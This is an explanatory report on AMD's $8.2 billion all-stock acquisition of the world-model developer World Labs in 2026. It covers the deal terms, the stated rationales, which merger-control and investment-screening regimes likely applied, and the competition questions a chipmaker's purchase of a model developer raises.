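# AMD's acquisition of World Labs: regulatory review, closing and integration

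## AMD, World Labs and the agreement of September 2026

Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), an American maker of processors and AI chips, agreed in September 2026 to buy World Labs, a San Francisco company that develops AI models of three-dimensional space. The companies announced the agreement on 28 September and valued it at about $8.2 billion, to be paid entirely in AMD shares. AMD announced on 16 November that it had completed the purchase, about six weeks before the end-of-year target. It was AMD's second-largest acquisition, after the chipmaker Xilinx, according to *用时46天，AMD正式收购李飞飞创办的World Labs* (张, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

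The deal depended on regulatory approvals. Neither company said in September which authorities would have to give them.

### The two companies

AMD sells central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in PCs and servers, and graphics processing units (GPUs), which suit AI because they do many calculations at once. It also sells networking hardware and software. Its customers range from cloud companies to makers of gaming machines, but data centers bring in the most revenue.

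In CPUs, AMD has caught up with its old rival Intel and has products that rank as the best in the industry, according to *Nvidia rival AMD to buy industry pioneer’s AI start-up World Labs* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. In AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models, the same report calls AMD "a distant second to Nvidia". As a rough measure of the gap, AMD's stock-market value at the time of the deal was about $1 trillion, after its shares had nearly tripled during 2026, while Nvidia's was more than $5 trillion.

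AMD is a distant second in this market, but its business is still very large. Leading AI developers have ordered its accelerators, called AMD Instinct, in quantities that the industry measures by the electricity the chips will draw. AMD has agreements with Meta for 6 gigawatts of GPUs and with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for up to 2 gigawatts. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

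World Labs, founded in 2024, was much smaller, with about 70 employees when it signed the agreement. They included a team of robotics specialists who joined in July 2026, when World Labs bought SceniX, a start-up whose software trains robots in realistic virtual environments. AMD's price works out to roughly $117 million per employee.

Much of the company's standing came from its co-founder and chief executive, Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University. Two decades ago Li created ImageNet, a huge database of pictures that helped make deep learning possible (Oreskovic, 2026, *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li*). World Labs' first product, Marble, generates 3D scenes that a user can move through. A newer model, Atlas, followed in September 2026, the month of the deal.

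### What a world model is

World Labs builds world models, which learn from material such as video, whereas large language models, the kind of system behind most chatbots, learn from text. A language model can write that a dropped ball will bounce because it has read many descriptions of balls. Given the first moments of the fall, a world model should be able to produce the rest of the motion, in which the ball hits the floor and rebounds to a slightly lower height. It learns these regularities from footage, much as a language model learns grammar from sentences, so nobody has to write the laws of motion into it.

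The prediction is more useful when it accounts for an action. If a robot is about to push the ball, a model that predicts the effect of the push lets the robot try the movement in simulation first, where a mistake does no damage. *Investing in World Labs* (2026), a post by AMD's venture arm, calls this "action-conditioned simulation" and presents it as a route from generated scenes to robotics.

World Labs has focused more on space than on motion. Its models generate, reconstruct and simulate interactive 3D environments from text, images or video, and the company also has technology for teaching robots. In remarks that 张 quotes, Li compared Atlas to a language model. Just as a language model uses a passage to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one, Atlas uses flat images to predict what the next viewpoint would show. Given a photograph of a ball in a room, such a model would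 have to predict how the room looks from behind the ball, including the parts that the camera did not capture.

Many people in the industry think that robots and self-driving cars will need models of this kind, but this is still unproven. World Labs also had competitors. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, launched a rival, AMI Labs, in March 2026. AMD was entering a field in which its main competitor, Nvidia, already had products. Nvidia has built its own world models and has worked with Wayve, a start-up that makes them for self-driving cars.

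### Investor and supplier before buyer

AMD was already an investor in World Labs when it made an offer for the company. Its investment arm, AMD Ventures, joined the Series B, usually a start-up's second large funding round, and invested again in 2026, when World Labs raised $1 billion. 张 dates the 2026 round to February, and AMD Ventures wrote about its part in it on 19 March. Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that represented AMD in the financing, lists the software company Autodesk, the asset manager Fidelity and AMD's main rival, Nvidia, among the other investors. Neither the law firm's notice nor AMD's post gives the size of AMD's stake.

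Li described Lisa Su, AMD's chair and chief executive, as a great friend and an early investor in World Labs.

The technical partnership began in 2025. World Labs (2026) said in its announcement of the sale that the work started with training and inference on AMD's GPUs. Training is the long, expensive process that produces a model, and inference is running the finished model for users. Both can be slow if the software doesn't suit the chip, so engineers from both companies have to adjust the code, and sometimes the model, to keep the hardware busy most of the time. In January 2026 Su and Li appeared together at CES, the consumer electronics fair in Las Vegas, and demonstrated Marble running faster on AMD chips.

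By March the relationship was also commercial. World Labs was to expand its computing on Instinct GPUs, and AMD was to help it reach customers alongside cloud companies. World Labs was thus AMD's customer and sales partner, as well as a company in which AMD owned shares. By the time of the purchase, the chips and the models had been linked in some form for at least a year. The purchase brought them under common ownership, whereas either side could have let the earlier relationship lapse. In its account of the partnership, AMD does not describe it as exclusive, and World Labs had at least some reason to consider other suppliers because Nvidia was among its shareholders.

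### The signed terms

AMD announced a definitive agreement to acquire World Labs in an all-stock transaction worth approximately $8.2 billion, according to *AMD to acquire World Labs to advance AI compute* (Gibson, 2026). AMD expected to complete the deal by the end of 2026, "subject to regulatory approvals and other customary closing conditions". World Labs' announcement described the timing and conditions in nearly the same words.

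Most of that is standard wording, which distinguishes signing from closing. A "definitive agreement" is a contract that commits the buyer and the sellers once they sign it, whereas earlier papers, such as a letter of intent, usually leave both sides free to walk away. Ownership passes only at closing, when the buyer pays and the sellers hand over their shares. Until then, the buyer and the company it is acquiring remain separate businesses.

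Small deals often sign and close on the same day. Large ones leave a gap because certain things have to happen first, and the contract lists them as closing conditions. A regulatory approval is the best-known example. If the law forbids the parties to complete before an authority has looked at the deal, the contract has to allow for the wait and for the possibility of a refusal. The "customary" conditions in such contracts typically include these:

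- No court has issued an order that blocks the deal.
- What each side told the other about its business is still true.
- Nothing has done serious lasting damage to the company on sale.

Neither announcement specified which of these applied to World Labs. The parties do not have to close while a condition remains open. Acquisition agreements commonly also set a date after which either side may abandon the deal. The end of 2026 was the companies' public estimate of when they would finish, not a deadline of that kind. Companies use the phrase "regulatory approvals" whether they expect one review or several, so the plural does not show that more than one authority had to act.

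AMD's purchase of World Labs closed on Friday 13 November, and AMD announced it the following Monday. Both 张 and 권 (2026), in *AMD, '월드랩스' 인수 완료…페이페이 리 앞세워 '피지컬 AI' 공략*, report the closing date from AMD's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The closing is good evidence that the companies had the approvals their contract required, but it does not show which authorities were involved or how closely any of them examined the deal.

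Because AMD paid in shares, it did not need to find $8.2 billion in cash. At closing, it created just under 15 million new shares and gave them to World Labs' owners, who became AMD shareholders. The value of the payment therefore depended on AMD's share price, and the figure announced in September was approximate.

### Why each side wanted the deal

AMD's main stated reason was that it needed to know where AI models are heading. A data-center chip takes years to design, and engineers have to decide how much memory it will have and how it will connect to other chips long before they can see what customers will run on it. Gibson reports AMD as saying that the spread of AI into robotics and simulation makes the demands on its chips more varied, and that a team that builds advanced models can help it plan for them. Su made the same case on Bloomberg Television, arguing that a company builds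 a better system when it understands more of that system from end to end. When the deal closed, Su went a little further, saying that AMD had to "optimize compute platforms and models together" (quoted in Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs*, 2026). That suggests that models would be designed to fit the chips, as well as the reverse.

AMD also wanted to offer more products and services, as data-center customers increasingly look for a supplier that can provide most of what they need to get a facility running. Nvidia was the first to bundle equipment and services with its AI chips. Shortly before the World Labs deal, it had agreed to pay about $13 billion for Hugging Face, a company best known for its online library of open AI models, which their developers let others download and run. Su said that AMD had already contributed models and would probably contribute more, and that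 the market would have both open and proprietary models.

The first of these reasons is plausible but does not explain why AMD needed to own World Labs. AMD was already working with the company's engineers, and could also learn from its own large customers, which run far more AI than World Labs did. Its agreement with Anthropic, for instance, provides for using Claude to tune workloads for Instinct chips and to speed up work on ROCm, AMD's software for programming its GPUs. AMD has also committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, without buying it.

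In the Bloomberg interview, Su gave access to the "world-class talent" that Li had assembled as the reason for the purchase. AMD could not have acquired that staff through a partnership. A large customer will share what a chipmaker needs to know to serve it, but its researchers still work for the customer and may be working with Nvidia at the same time. After the acquisition, World Labs' researchers would work for AMD. If the staff were the main reason for the purchase, the price looks less strange, but AMD could lose much of what it bought if they resign.

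World Labs gave different reasons, saying that it wanted to scale up its work, reach more people and get "closer to the hardware". Li told Bloomberg that the company's growing ambitions had increased its need for computing power, and argued in a post on X that AI without a dedicated hardware effort is inefficient and hard to scale. Li added that, for World Labs' purposes, such AI also "remains trapped in the digital world". The company had raised $1 billion only that February, and did not mention a shortage of money in its announcement. However, training leading models is so expensive that a 70-person start-up with a billion dollars could still want a chipmaker's backing.

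Both companies also said the deal would strengthen an open AI ecosystem. AMD uses openness partly to set itself apart from Nvidia, whose customers often find it hard to switch to other chips and software. World Labs went further and promised "widely accessible open models", but did not name a model or give a date.

AMD's shares were roughly flat in after-hours trading on the day of the announcement, Oreskovic reported. The purchase price was less than one percent of AMD's market value of about $1 trillion.

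## Which merger laws could apply to the purchase

Merger control laws require companies to tell a competition authority about certain purchases, which the authority can then clear, restrict or block. Whether a purchase falls under such a law depends mostly on thresholds that each country sets, usually for the companies' sales or the price of the deal. AMD and World Labs did not name the authorities whose approval they needed, so the thresholds are the best guide to which ones might have had the power to review the purchase.

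Whether a merger law applies to the purchase depends largely on whether the law's test is based on price or sales. The US test uses the price, which was $8.2 billion, while most other laws use sales. World Labs has published no sales figures, but it had about 70 employees and had opened its first product to the general public less than a year before it signed the agreement.

### Who had to file in the United States

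The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976 requires the parties to a large deal to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Antitrust Division of the Justice Department before they complete it. According to the FTC, they may not close the deal until a set waiting period has passed or the government has ended the wait early.

The FTC adjusts the size thresholds every year to follow the growth of the economy. For 2026, the FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* gives the figures that produce these bands:

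- At $133.9 million or less, a deal needs no filing.
- Between $133.9 million and $535.5 million, the answer depends on the size of the companies. Broadly, one side must have at least $267.8 million in annual sales or total assets, and the other at least $26.8 million.
- Above $535.5 million, the size of the companies no longer matters, as Mondaq's *FTC Announces 2026 Revised Thresholds and Filing Fees for HSR Filings* explains.

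AMD's purchase was worth about 15 times the top threshold, so World Labs' revenue was irrelevant in the US. AMD's share price would have had to fall by more than 90 percent to change that. Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Trade Commission Announces 2026 HSR Thresholds and Filing Fees* notes that the thresholds in force at closing apply, whereas the fee depends on the date of filing. The 2026 figures took effect on 17 February and covered both.

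Unless an unusual exemption applied, AMD and World Labs almost certainly had to file under the HSR Act. This is an inference from the law and the price, because neither company's September announcement mentions the Act.

Both sides of a deal file under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act. Morgan Lewis' *FTC Raises Hart-Scott-Rodino Thresholds and Filing Fees for 2026* (2026) uses the Act's terms for them, the "acquiring person" and the "acquired person". Each "person" is the company or individual at the top of the ownership chain. AMD is its own "person", and World Labs would be too, unless one of its shareholders held at least half the votes or could appoint at least half the board.

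The buyer owes the filing fee, although the parties can agree to share it. Deals of $5.869 billion or more fall in the highest of the six fee tiers, so the fee here would have been $2.46 million, about 0.03 percent of the price.

Paying in shares could also have required extra filings. The HSR rules treat a World Labs shareholder's receipt of AMD shares as a separate acquisition, and the shareholder may have to file and wait if the resulting stake in AMD is worth more than $133.9 million. Passive investors with no more than 10 percent of a company are usually exempt, but the FTC does not regard a company's own executives as passive. Fei-Fei Li, who was to become an AMD executive vice-president, probably could not have used that exemption. The threshold is only about 1.6 percent of the purchase price, and founders of two-year-old start-ups often own a much larger share of their companies.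 Li may well have needed a separate filing, but this is also an inference, because World Labs did not say who owned how much of the company when it announced the sale.

### What the notification contains

An HSR notification is a form with documents attached. The FTC introduced a much longer version of the form in February 2025. The new version required narrative disclosures and a wider set of documents, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *HSR Update Fifth Circuit Action Reinstates Prior HSR Rules and Form*. A federal district court struck down the longer form on 12 February 2026, holding that the FTC had exceeded its authority. On 19 March, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit refused to keep it in force while the FTC appealed.

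The agencies went back to the older form that day, but they still accept the longer one from companies that prefer it. The FTC's page described the same arrangement in late July. Unless the appeals court ruled in the following weeks, that arrangement still applied in October, when AMD and World Labs would most likely have been filing or waiting.

The older form asks for the agreement, recent financial statements, revenue by industry code, and lists of subsidiaries and significant shareholders. Each company must also submit internal studies and presentations in which its officers or directors assessed the deal's effect on competitors, markets or market shares, along with papers on the savings or other benefits they expected. These internal papers are usually the most revealing part of the filing. Both companies must swear that they intend in good faith to complete the deal.

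The older form works best for mergers of direct rivals, because it shows an overlap when both companies report revenue under the same industry code. A chipmaker and a model developer would probably report under different codes, so the form could show no overlap even though one company supplies the other. The longer form would have required AMD and World Labs to describe their supply relationship. With the older form, the agencies' staff have to learn about it from the companies' internal papers, the press or their own questions.

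Katten's *FTC Reverts to Prior HSR Form After Fifth Circuit Denies Stay* warns companies whose deals are likely to draw close scrutiny that staff may still ask for much the same information later, and can compel it with a second request.

### The waiting period

The ordinary waiting period is 30 days, according to Lewis Rice's *FTC Increases HSR Thresholds and Filing Fees for 2026*. It starts when the agencies have received complete forms from both sides, and if the last day falls on a weekend or public holiday, it runs to the next working day. Companies can file with a signed letter of intent, so the period can start before they sign a definitive agreement. A buyer that takes control before the period ends risks a civil penalty of more than $50,000 for each day in violation.

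In the first days, the two agencies decide which one, if either, will investigate the deal. That agency's staff read the documents, may question the companies and often call customers and competitors. The 30 days can then end in several ways.

**Early termination.** The agencies can end the waiting period early if they see no reason to continue. They must publish each such decision, which is one of the few ways an HSR filing can become public, because the statute otherwise keeps filings confidential. Early termination was probably available to AMD in 2026. The FTC suspended it in February 2021 but said in 2024 that it would lift the suspension once the longer form took effect, and its current page lists early termination as one of the two ways in which parties become free to close. Mondaq's *US Antitrust Agency Publishes Revised HSR Notification Thresholds and Filing Fees* describes early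 termination as suspended "for nearly two years", but that would fit early 2023 better than 2026.

If the agencies do nothing, the waiting period expires and the parties may close the deal. In most reported deals, the period expires this way or the agencies end it early.

**Withdrawal and refiling.** If agency staff have nearly finished their review by day 30 but still have questions, the buyer can withdraw its notification and refile within two business days. This gives the agency another 30 days, and the buyer pays no second fee. Companies accept the delay to avoid an in-depth investigation, which often takes longer.

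The agency can issue a **second request** for more documents and data, which extends the waiting period until 30 days after both companies have substantially complied. Complying usually takes months because the request can cover millions of documents, and the companies often agree separately to give the agency more time. The agencies issue second requests in only a few percent of reported deals.

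By the time AMD signed, the Justice Department had tried to make this last stage less burdensome. *Assessing DOJ Antitrust's New, Faster Merger Review Option*, a Law360 analysis by Paul Weiss attorneys, describes a "targeted" second request and new model timing. The attorneys saw these changes as a sign of a friendlier attitude to business than under the previous administration. Even a narrower second request would have put the companies' end-of-year target at some risk.

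### Why expiry is not approval

The companies' phrase "regulatory approvals" only loosely describes the US procedure. The end of the waiting period lifts the legal bar on closing, but the agencies do not rule that the deal is lawful. The parties then have a year to close before they would need to file again.

An agency has to sue to stop a deal. The Justice Department sues in federal court. The FTC has traditionally also been able to hold a trial before its own administrative judge, and has used the federal courts mainly to delay a deal while that trial was pending. Law360's *FTC's Ferguson* reported in September 2026 that the agency was moving to challenge mergers only in federal court, and that its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had warned companies against fighting the change.

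Under the HSR Act, an agency's failure to act also expressly does not bar a later case. For example, the FTC reviewed Facebook's purchase of Instagram in 2012 and let it go ahead, then sued in 2020 to undo that purchase and the purchase of WhatsApp. Facebook, now Meta, won at trial in November 2025, which shows how hard it is to undo an old merger, but only after five years of litigation. State attorneys general and private parties can sue as well.

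Like any buyer that has closed after a waiting period, AMD is free to own World Labs, but the agencies could still challenge the purchase. A challenge would be more likely if AMD later gave rivals or customers a reason to complain, for instance by making World Labs' models work worse on other companies' chips.

### The European Union after Illumina

The European Commission reviews a deal if the companies' sales meet either of two tests in the EU Merger Regulation. The main test requires combined worldwide sales of more than €5 billion, and EU sales of more than €250 million for each of at least two of the companies. The other test has lower thresholds and adds conditions for individual countries, but still requires EU sales of more than €100 million for each of at least two companies. Because the deal has one buyer and one target, World Labs would need more than €100 million of EU sales to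 meet even the second test.

World Labs almost certainly did not earn €100 million in Europe in the year that counts under the regulation. That is the last financial year with audited accounts, which for a 2026 deal would normally be 2025. World Labs' *Marble* (2025) announced on 12 November 2025 that the model was open to anyone, after a period with a limited set of test users. If the company's financial year follows the calendar, its 2025 accounts include about seven weeks of general sales. No public document gives the amount, but a start-up that earned €100 million in Europe in seven weeks would surely have mentioned it.

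A few years ago, falling below the thresholds would not have ruled out a review by the Commission. Article 22 of the regulation lets EU countries refer a deal below the thresholds to the Commission if it affects trade between them and threatens competition. In 2021 the Commission began to encourage referrals from countries that had no power to review the deal themselves. It used this approach when Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay about $8 billion for Grail, a developer of cancer tests with no sales in the EU. France referred the deal, other countries joined the referral, and the Commission prohibited the deal in 2022.

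On 3 September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had no right to take the case, because a country cannot refer a deal that its own merger law gives it no power to examine. As in AMD's purchase, an American supplier had bought an American developer that depended on its kind of product and had little or no European revenue, and the price was about the same. If AMD had signed in 2022, its lawyers would have had to take seriously the risk of a referral from any EU country.

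The judgment left a narrower route to review by the European Commission. Several countries, including Italy, Denmark, Ireland and Sweden, let their authorities call in some deals below the national thresholds. A country that uses this power can still refer the deal to the Commission. Italy did so in 2024, when Nvidia was buying Run:ai, a small Israeli company whose software divides work among GPUs. The Commission accepted the referral and cleared the purchase without conditions that December. Nvidia went to court to challenge the Commission's right to review the deal.

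AMD's deal meets the sales test for Italy's competition authority to request notification. One of the alternative conditions is combined worldwide sales above €5 billion, and AMD alone exceeds that several times over. The authority must also see a concrete risk to competition in Italy and act within six months of closing, which gives it until May 2027. The companies' announcements mention no such request, and a start-up with little European business is an unlikely target, but no law rules one out.

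### Germany, Austria and India: laws that count the price

In 2017, Germany and Austria added a test based on the value of the deal to their merger laws, because some very expensive purchases of young companies had fallen below their sales thresholds. The standard example is Facebook's $19 billion purchase of WhatsApp, which had a huge number of users but hardly any revenue at the time.

In Germany the main conditions of that test are these:

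- The companies have combined worldwide sales above €500 million, and one of them has more than €50 million in Germany.
- The price is above €400 million.
- The target has substantial operations in Germany.

The purchase price was more than fifteen times the German threshold, and AMD very probably meets the sales conditions. Austria's test has lower thresholds, requiring a price above €200 million, combined worldwide sales above €300 million and combined Austrian sales above €15 million. The target must also be significantly active in Austria. Whether either country's test is met therefore depends on World Labs' local presence.

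Under the two authorities' joint guidance, staff, research or users in the country can be enough to count as such a presence. Low sales can show that a company is not very active in a country, but only if sales are a fair measure of its market position. They might not be for Marble, which was on general sale for seven weeks of the last financial year. Applying the guidance requires knowing how many people and businesses in Germany and Austria used Marble and whether World Labs had anyone working there, but this information is not public.

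A 2024 case suggests how Germany would decide. Microsoft had hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, the American developer of the chatbot Pi, and licensed its technology. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, concluded that this amounted to a merger, but that it had no jurisdiction because Inflection lacked substantial operations in Germany. World Labs had a more specialized product and probably had fewer German users than Pi, which was free. Therefore, probably neither Germany nor Austria required a filing, but this inference is much weaker than the one about the EU thresholds. The first phase of a review takes a month in Germany and four weeks in Austria, so a filing in either country would not have threatened the companies' target date.

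India's newer test is easier for a small online company to meet. Since September 2024, India has required a filing for deals worth more than 20 billion rupees, a little over $200 million, if the target has substantial business operations there. A digital services provider meets that condition if at least 10 percent of its users worldwide are in India, whatever its revenue. World Labs lets anyone sign up for Marble and has not said where its users live. India has a very large number of software developers and visual-effects artists, so a 10 percent share is quite possible, but it is unclear whether AMD had to file there.

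### The United Kingdom

Unlike the other regimes, the UK does not require companies to notify a merger, but the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) may investigate after the deal closes. It has four months from then, or from when the deal becomes public if that is later, which for AMD means until mid-March 2027. During an investigation, it can order the buyer to keep the two businesses separate.

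The CMA needs one of three grounds for jurisdiction. The simplest is that the target has more than £100 million in UK sales, which World Labs almost certainly did not have. The second is that the two companies together supply at least 25 percent of a type of product or service in the UK and the deal increases that share. AMD and World Labs sell different things, so the second ground does not easily apply either, although the CMA has wide freedom in how it describes the product or service.

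The UK merger test in force since January 2025 fits the purchase better because it doesn't require the companies' products to overlap. One company must have at least 33 percent of the supply of some product in the UK and more than £350 million of UK sales, while the other needs only a link to the UK, such as customers there. A few British subscribers to Marble might give World Labs that link.

AMD's part is harder to judge. It is strong in processors for PCs, servers and game consoles, and might well have a third of one of those markets. Its UK sales are less certain, because AMD sells many of its chips to manufacturers in Asia, and those would not normally count as UK sales even if the finished computer ends up in the UK.

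The CMA also reviewed Microsoft's arrangement with Inflection in 2024. Unlike the Bundeskartellamt, it found that it had jurisdiction, and it cleared the deal after a first-phase investigation. A target's small size does not rule out a CMA review. But the companies had no duty to file, and neither has mentioned a British review, so there probably was none.

### China

China matters because AMD has been through a difficult merger review there before. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), the country's competition authority, cleared AMD's purchase of Xilinx in January 2022, more than a year after the companies announced the deal, and set conditions on how AMD would continue to supply Chinese customers.

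China's current merger filing thresholds date from January 2024. Both of the alternative tests require at least two of the companies to have had more than 800 million yuan (roughly $110 million) of sales in China in the last financial year. AMD sells several billion dollars' worth of products there. A mandatory filing is very unlikely because World Labs would also have to exceed the threshold, and Marble was on general sale for only seven weeks of that year. World Labs' revenue in China is not public, and a figure above the threshold would change this conclusion.

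SAMR can also demand a filing for a deal below the thresholds if it has evidence that the deal may restrict competition. In March 2024, it ordered Qualcomm, the American phone chip maker, to file for its planned purchase of Autotalks, a small Israeli company that makes communication chips for cars. Qualcomm replied that it would drop the purchase, but completed it in June 2025 without filing. SAMR opened an investigation that October, when trade relations with the US were tense.

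That case makes China the hardest of these authorities to predict. In it, an American chip company was buying a small foreign firm, and SAMR stepped in although the deal fell below the thresholds. But China has a large industry making cars with such chips, while World Labs has no known business there. If SAMR had demanded a filing from AMD, a closing within seven weeks of signing would have been very fast compared with the Xilinx review, so it is reasonable to infer that SAMR did not demand one.

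### Foreign-investment review

Governments also screen purchases for national security risks, under laws separate from merger control. In the US, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal departments led by the Treasury, does this screening. It reviews deals that give a foreign buyer control of an American business, and some smaller foreign investments in sensitive businesses. AMD is an American company with headquarters in California and widely held shares, so its purchase of World Labs, another Californian company, would not ordinarily come before the committee, however sensitive the technology.

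Paying in shares does not change that. Any foreign investors in World Labs would have received AMD stock, but the new shares totaled less than one percent of AMD, too little to give anyone control.

Other countries also screen foreign investment, and AMD would count as a foreign buyer under their laws. Most of these laws apply to purchases of companies with a subsidiary, staff or assets in the country. The UK's National Security and Investment Act, for example, requires approval before the purchase of a company that does certain AI work in Britain. World Labs has announced no operations outside the US, so such a filing is unlikely, though this is also an inference.

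Every result in the table below is an inference from the law and from what the companies have made public. No authority or company has confirmed these results.

| Regime | Test that matters | Likely result (all inferred) | Missing fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, HSR Act | Deal worth more than $535.5 million | Both companies had to file; close to certain | Date of filing and how the waiting period ended |
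| US, HSR Act, World Labs shareholders | AMD shares worth more than $133.9 million, no exemption | One or more founders may have had to file | Individual shareholdings |
| EU thresholds | More than €100 million of EU sales by World Labs | No filing; very likely | World Labs' EU sales |
| EU referral | A country with power over the deal refers it | No referral; likely | Whether any national authority called the deal in |
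| Germany | Price above €400 million and substantial German operations | Probably no filing | German users, customers and staff |
| Austria | Price above €200 million and significant Austrian activity | Probably no filing | Austrian users, customers and staff |
| India | Price above 20 billion rupees and 10 percent of users in India | Open | Share of Marble users in India |
| UK | AMD with 33 percent of a UK market and £350 million of UK sales; World Labs with a UK link | No duty to file; an investigation is possible but unlikely | AMD's UK sales and market shares |
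| China thresholds | More than 800 million yuan of Chinese sales by World Labs | No filing; very likely | World Labs' Chinese sales |
| China call-in | Evidence that the deal may restrict competition | Probably not used | Whether SAMR contacted AMD |
| US foreign-investment review | A foreign buyer | No review; close to certain | None that would change the result |

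## The competition questions when a chipmaker buys a model developer

No authority has publicly raised a competition concern about AMD's purchase of World Labs. Neither the companies nor reports of the closing, such as EconoTimes' *AMD Completes World Labs Acquisition, Expanding Its AI Research Team* (2026), have mentioned one. But the US agencies almost certainly received a filing, which gave them at least a few weeks to consider the deal. Their published guidelines show what they would have looked for.

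### The guidelines in force in autumn 2026

The FTC and the Justice Department issued their current Merger Guidelines in December 2023, under the Biden administration. The guidelines describe how the agencies judge whether a merger is likely to reduce competition, and courts often consult them although they are not law. They put more weight than before on vertical mergers, potential competition and effects on workers, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026).

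The Trump administration kept the Biden-era merger guidelines. Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, told staff so in February 2025, and the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief did the same, as Vedder's *FTC and DOJ Affirm Commitment to Biden Era Merger Guidelines* reports. Ferguson argued that guidelines that changed with every administration would be nearly worthless to businesses and courts. The agencies may still have changed which cases they bring. Cleary Gottlieb's *Navigating the Evolving Global Antitrust Landscape* expected them to return to more traditional cases, against mergers between direct rivals or between a supplier and its customer.

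AMD's purchase is a merger between a supplier and a customer. In the past, the agencies seldom challenged such mergers unless the companies were very strong in their own markets. JD Supra's *What Do the Guidelines Say?*, a commentary on the earlier 2020 guidelines, puts the typical market shares in challenged deals at "often above 50%". The 2023 guidelines also use that figure. If a company has more than half the market for a product its rivals need, the agencies generally infer that it has, or nearly has, monopoly power over that product.

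### Did AMD and World Labs compete?

Two companies overlap horizontally if customers might choose between their products. AMD mainly sells processors. World Labs' Atlas generates images and video from a chosen camera position and reconstructs real places in 3D from photographs (World Labs, *Atlas*, 2026). A customer who needs a processor would not consider Atlas as a substitute, so these products do not compete.

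AMD makes some AI models of its own. Silo AI, a Finnish company it bought in 2024, develops Poro and Viking, open language models that AMD presents as multilingual and built on its platforms. They produce text rather than scenes, so they hardly compete with Atlas. AMD's researchers have also released small models that make images and short videos. Atlas can also make images from text, so there is a tiny overlap.

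The agencies measure concentration by adding the squares of all the companies' market shares. A merger raises the total by twice the product of the two companies' shares. Even if World Labs had 20 percent of a market for image and scene generation and AMD had 1 percent, the increase would be 2 × 20 × 1, or 40 points. Under the guidelines, the agencies presume harm only if the increase is more than 100 points and either the market is already highly concentrated or the merged company has more than 30 percent of it.

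The agencies can also object if one company would probably have entered the other's market on its own. AMD could have built a world model, but many companies with more experience training large models could have too, so losing one possible entrant would matter little. The two companies also competed to hire AI researchers, but dozens of larger employers want the same people, and World Labs had only about 70 staff.

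### How foreclosure works

The vertical link is easier to find. AMD sells accelerators and World Labs uses them to train and run its models. A merger like this can harm competition through foreclosure, in which the merged company cuts rivals off from something they need or gives them worse terms. To show that this is likely, an authority has to establish a chain of three things:

- **Ability.** The merged company controls something that rivals need and cannot easily replace.
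- **Incentive.** It would gain more from weakening those rivals than it would lose in sales to them or their customers.
- **Effect.** The rivals would become weak enough for customers to face higher prices, worse products or less innovation.

If any one of these is missing, the theory fails. Foreclosure could work in either direction here, with AMD using World Labs' models against other chipmakers or its own chips against other model developers.

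### Making World Labs' models worse on Nvidia chips

World Labs' models have run well on Nvidia hardware. *RTFM* (2025) introduced a model that generates video in real time on a single H100, an Nvidia data-center GPU. AMD could change this without sabotaging anything if its engineers stopped tuning new models for CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs, and tuned them only for AMD's Instinct GPUs.

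Whether that would hurt Nvidia depends on how customers get the models. Most now use them over the internet. Frameboy, a demonstration of Atlas, streams images from cloud GPUs to the user's browser (World Labs, *Frameboy*, 2026). World Labs picks the GPUs, and the user doesn't know or care which brand they are. If World Labs moved everything to Instinct, Nvidia would lose the orders of one small developer.

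If World Labs published open models, as it has promised, AMD would have even less control over which chips they run on. Unless the license forbade it, other people could adapt the models to Nvidia's chips, as they routinely do with open models.

The theory works best if World Labs sells a closed model that customers run on their own machines. Robot makers are a plausible example of such customers. Deutscher (2026) reports in *AMD acquires world model developer World Labs for $8.2B* that Atlas can build a virtual copy of a factory from a few photos, and that AMD sells the Ryzen AI Embedded X100 line of robot chips. AMD could choose to sell Atlas and the chips only as a package.

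AMD might profit from dropping World Labs customers who use Nvidia chips, because chips cost much more than software subscriptions. In an invented example, World Labs earns $2,000 a year from each of 100 customers, 90 of whom use Nvidia chips. Dropping those 90 would cost $180,000 a year. If AMD makes $100,000 from each customer that switches to its chips, it would need only two of the 90 to switch to more than cover the first year's loss.

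But a customer would replace expensive chips and rewrite its software only if it had no good substitute for the model, and there are several. Nvidia offers its own world models, called Cosmos, along with simulation and robotics software. Google has built world models, and LeCun's AMI Labs is developing them. World Labs says that Atlas outperforms specialized models at 3D reconstruction, so an authority could still define a narrow market in which World Labs leads. Even in that market, customers had little time to become dependent on Atlas. World Labs says it released the model on 12 November, four days before AMD announced that the purchase was complete, though it had earlier offered the model through early access and previews.

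The effect on Nvidia would be small because it leads the AI accelerator market by a wide margin and has its own models to offer. A small chipmaker with no world model would be affected more, though it could use open models from other developers.

### Favoring World Labs over other chip customers

AMD could also use its chips to help World Labs against competing developers. It could deliver to World Labs first, charge others more, or give them less help from its engineers. But AMD is a distant second in accelerators, so a developer it treated badly could buy from Nvidia, or rent chips that Google or Amazon designed. The developer could even rent AMD's own chips from a cloud company, since AMD does not normally decide whom a cloud company serves. AMD's position would matter more during a shortage, when Nvidia could not supply every developer that left AMD.

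AMD's largest customers also have a lot of bargaining power. Its agreements with Meta and Anthropic cover up to 8 gigawatts of chips. A gigawatt of AI chips costs at least $10 billion by common industry estimates, so the two agreements could be worth about ten times the price of World Labs. Meta has developed its own world models, so it is one of the companies AMD could try to disadvantage. But AMD would be foolish to risk such a large order to help a 70-person subsidiary. AMD's planned investment in Anthropic also gives it a reason to want Anthropic to do well.

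A start-up has no such protection. Losing AMI Labs as a customer, for example, would barely affect AMD, so AMD has less incentive to treat small developers fairly. But the harm to competition would be limited if those developers could get chips elsewhere.

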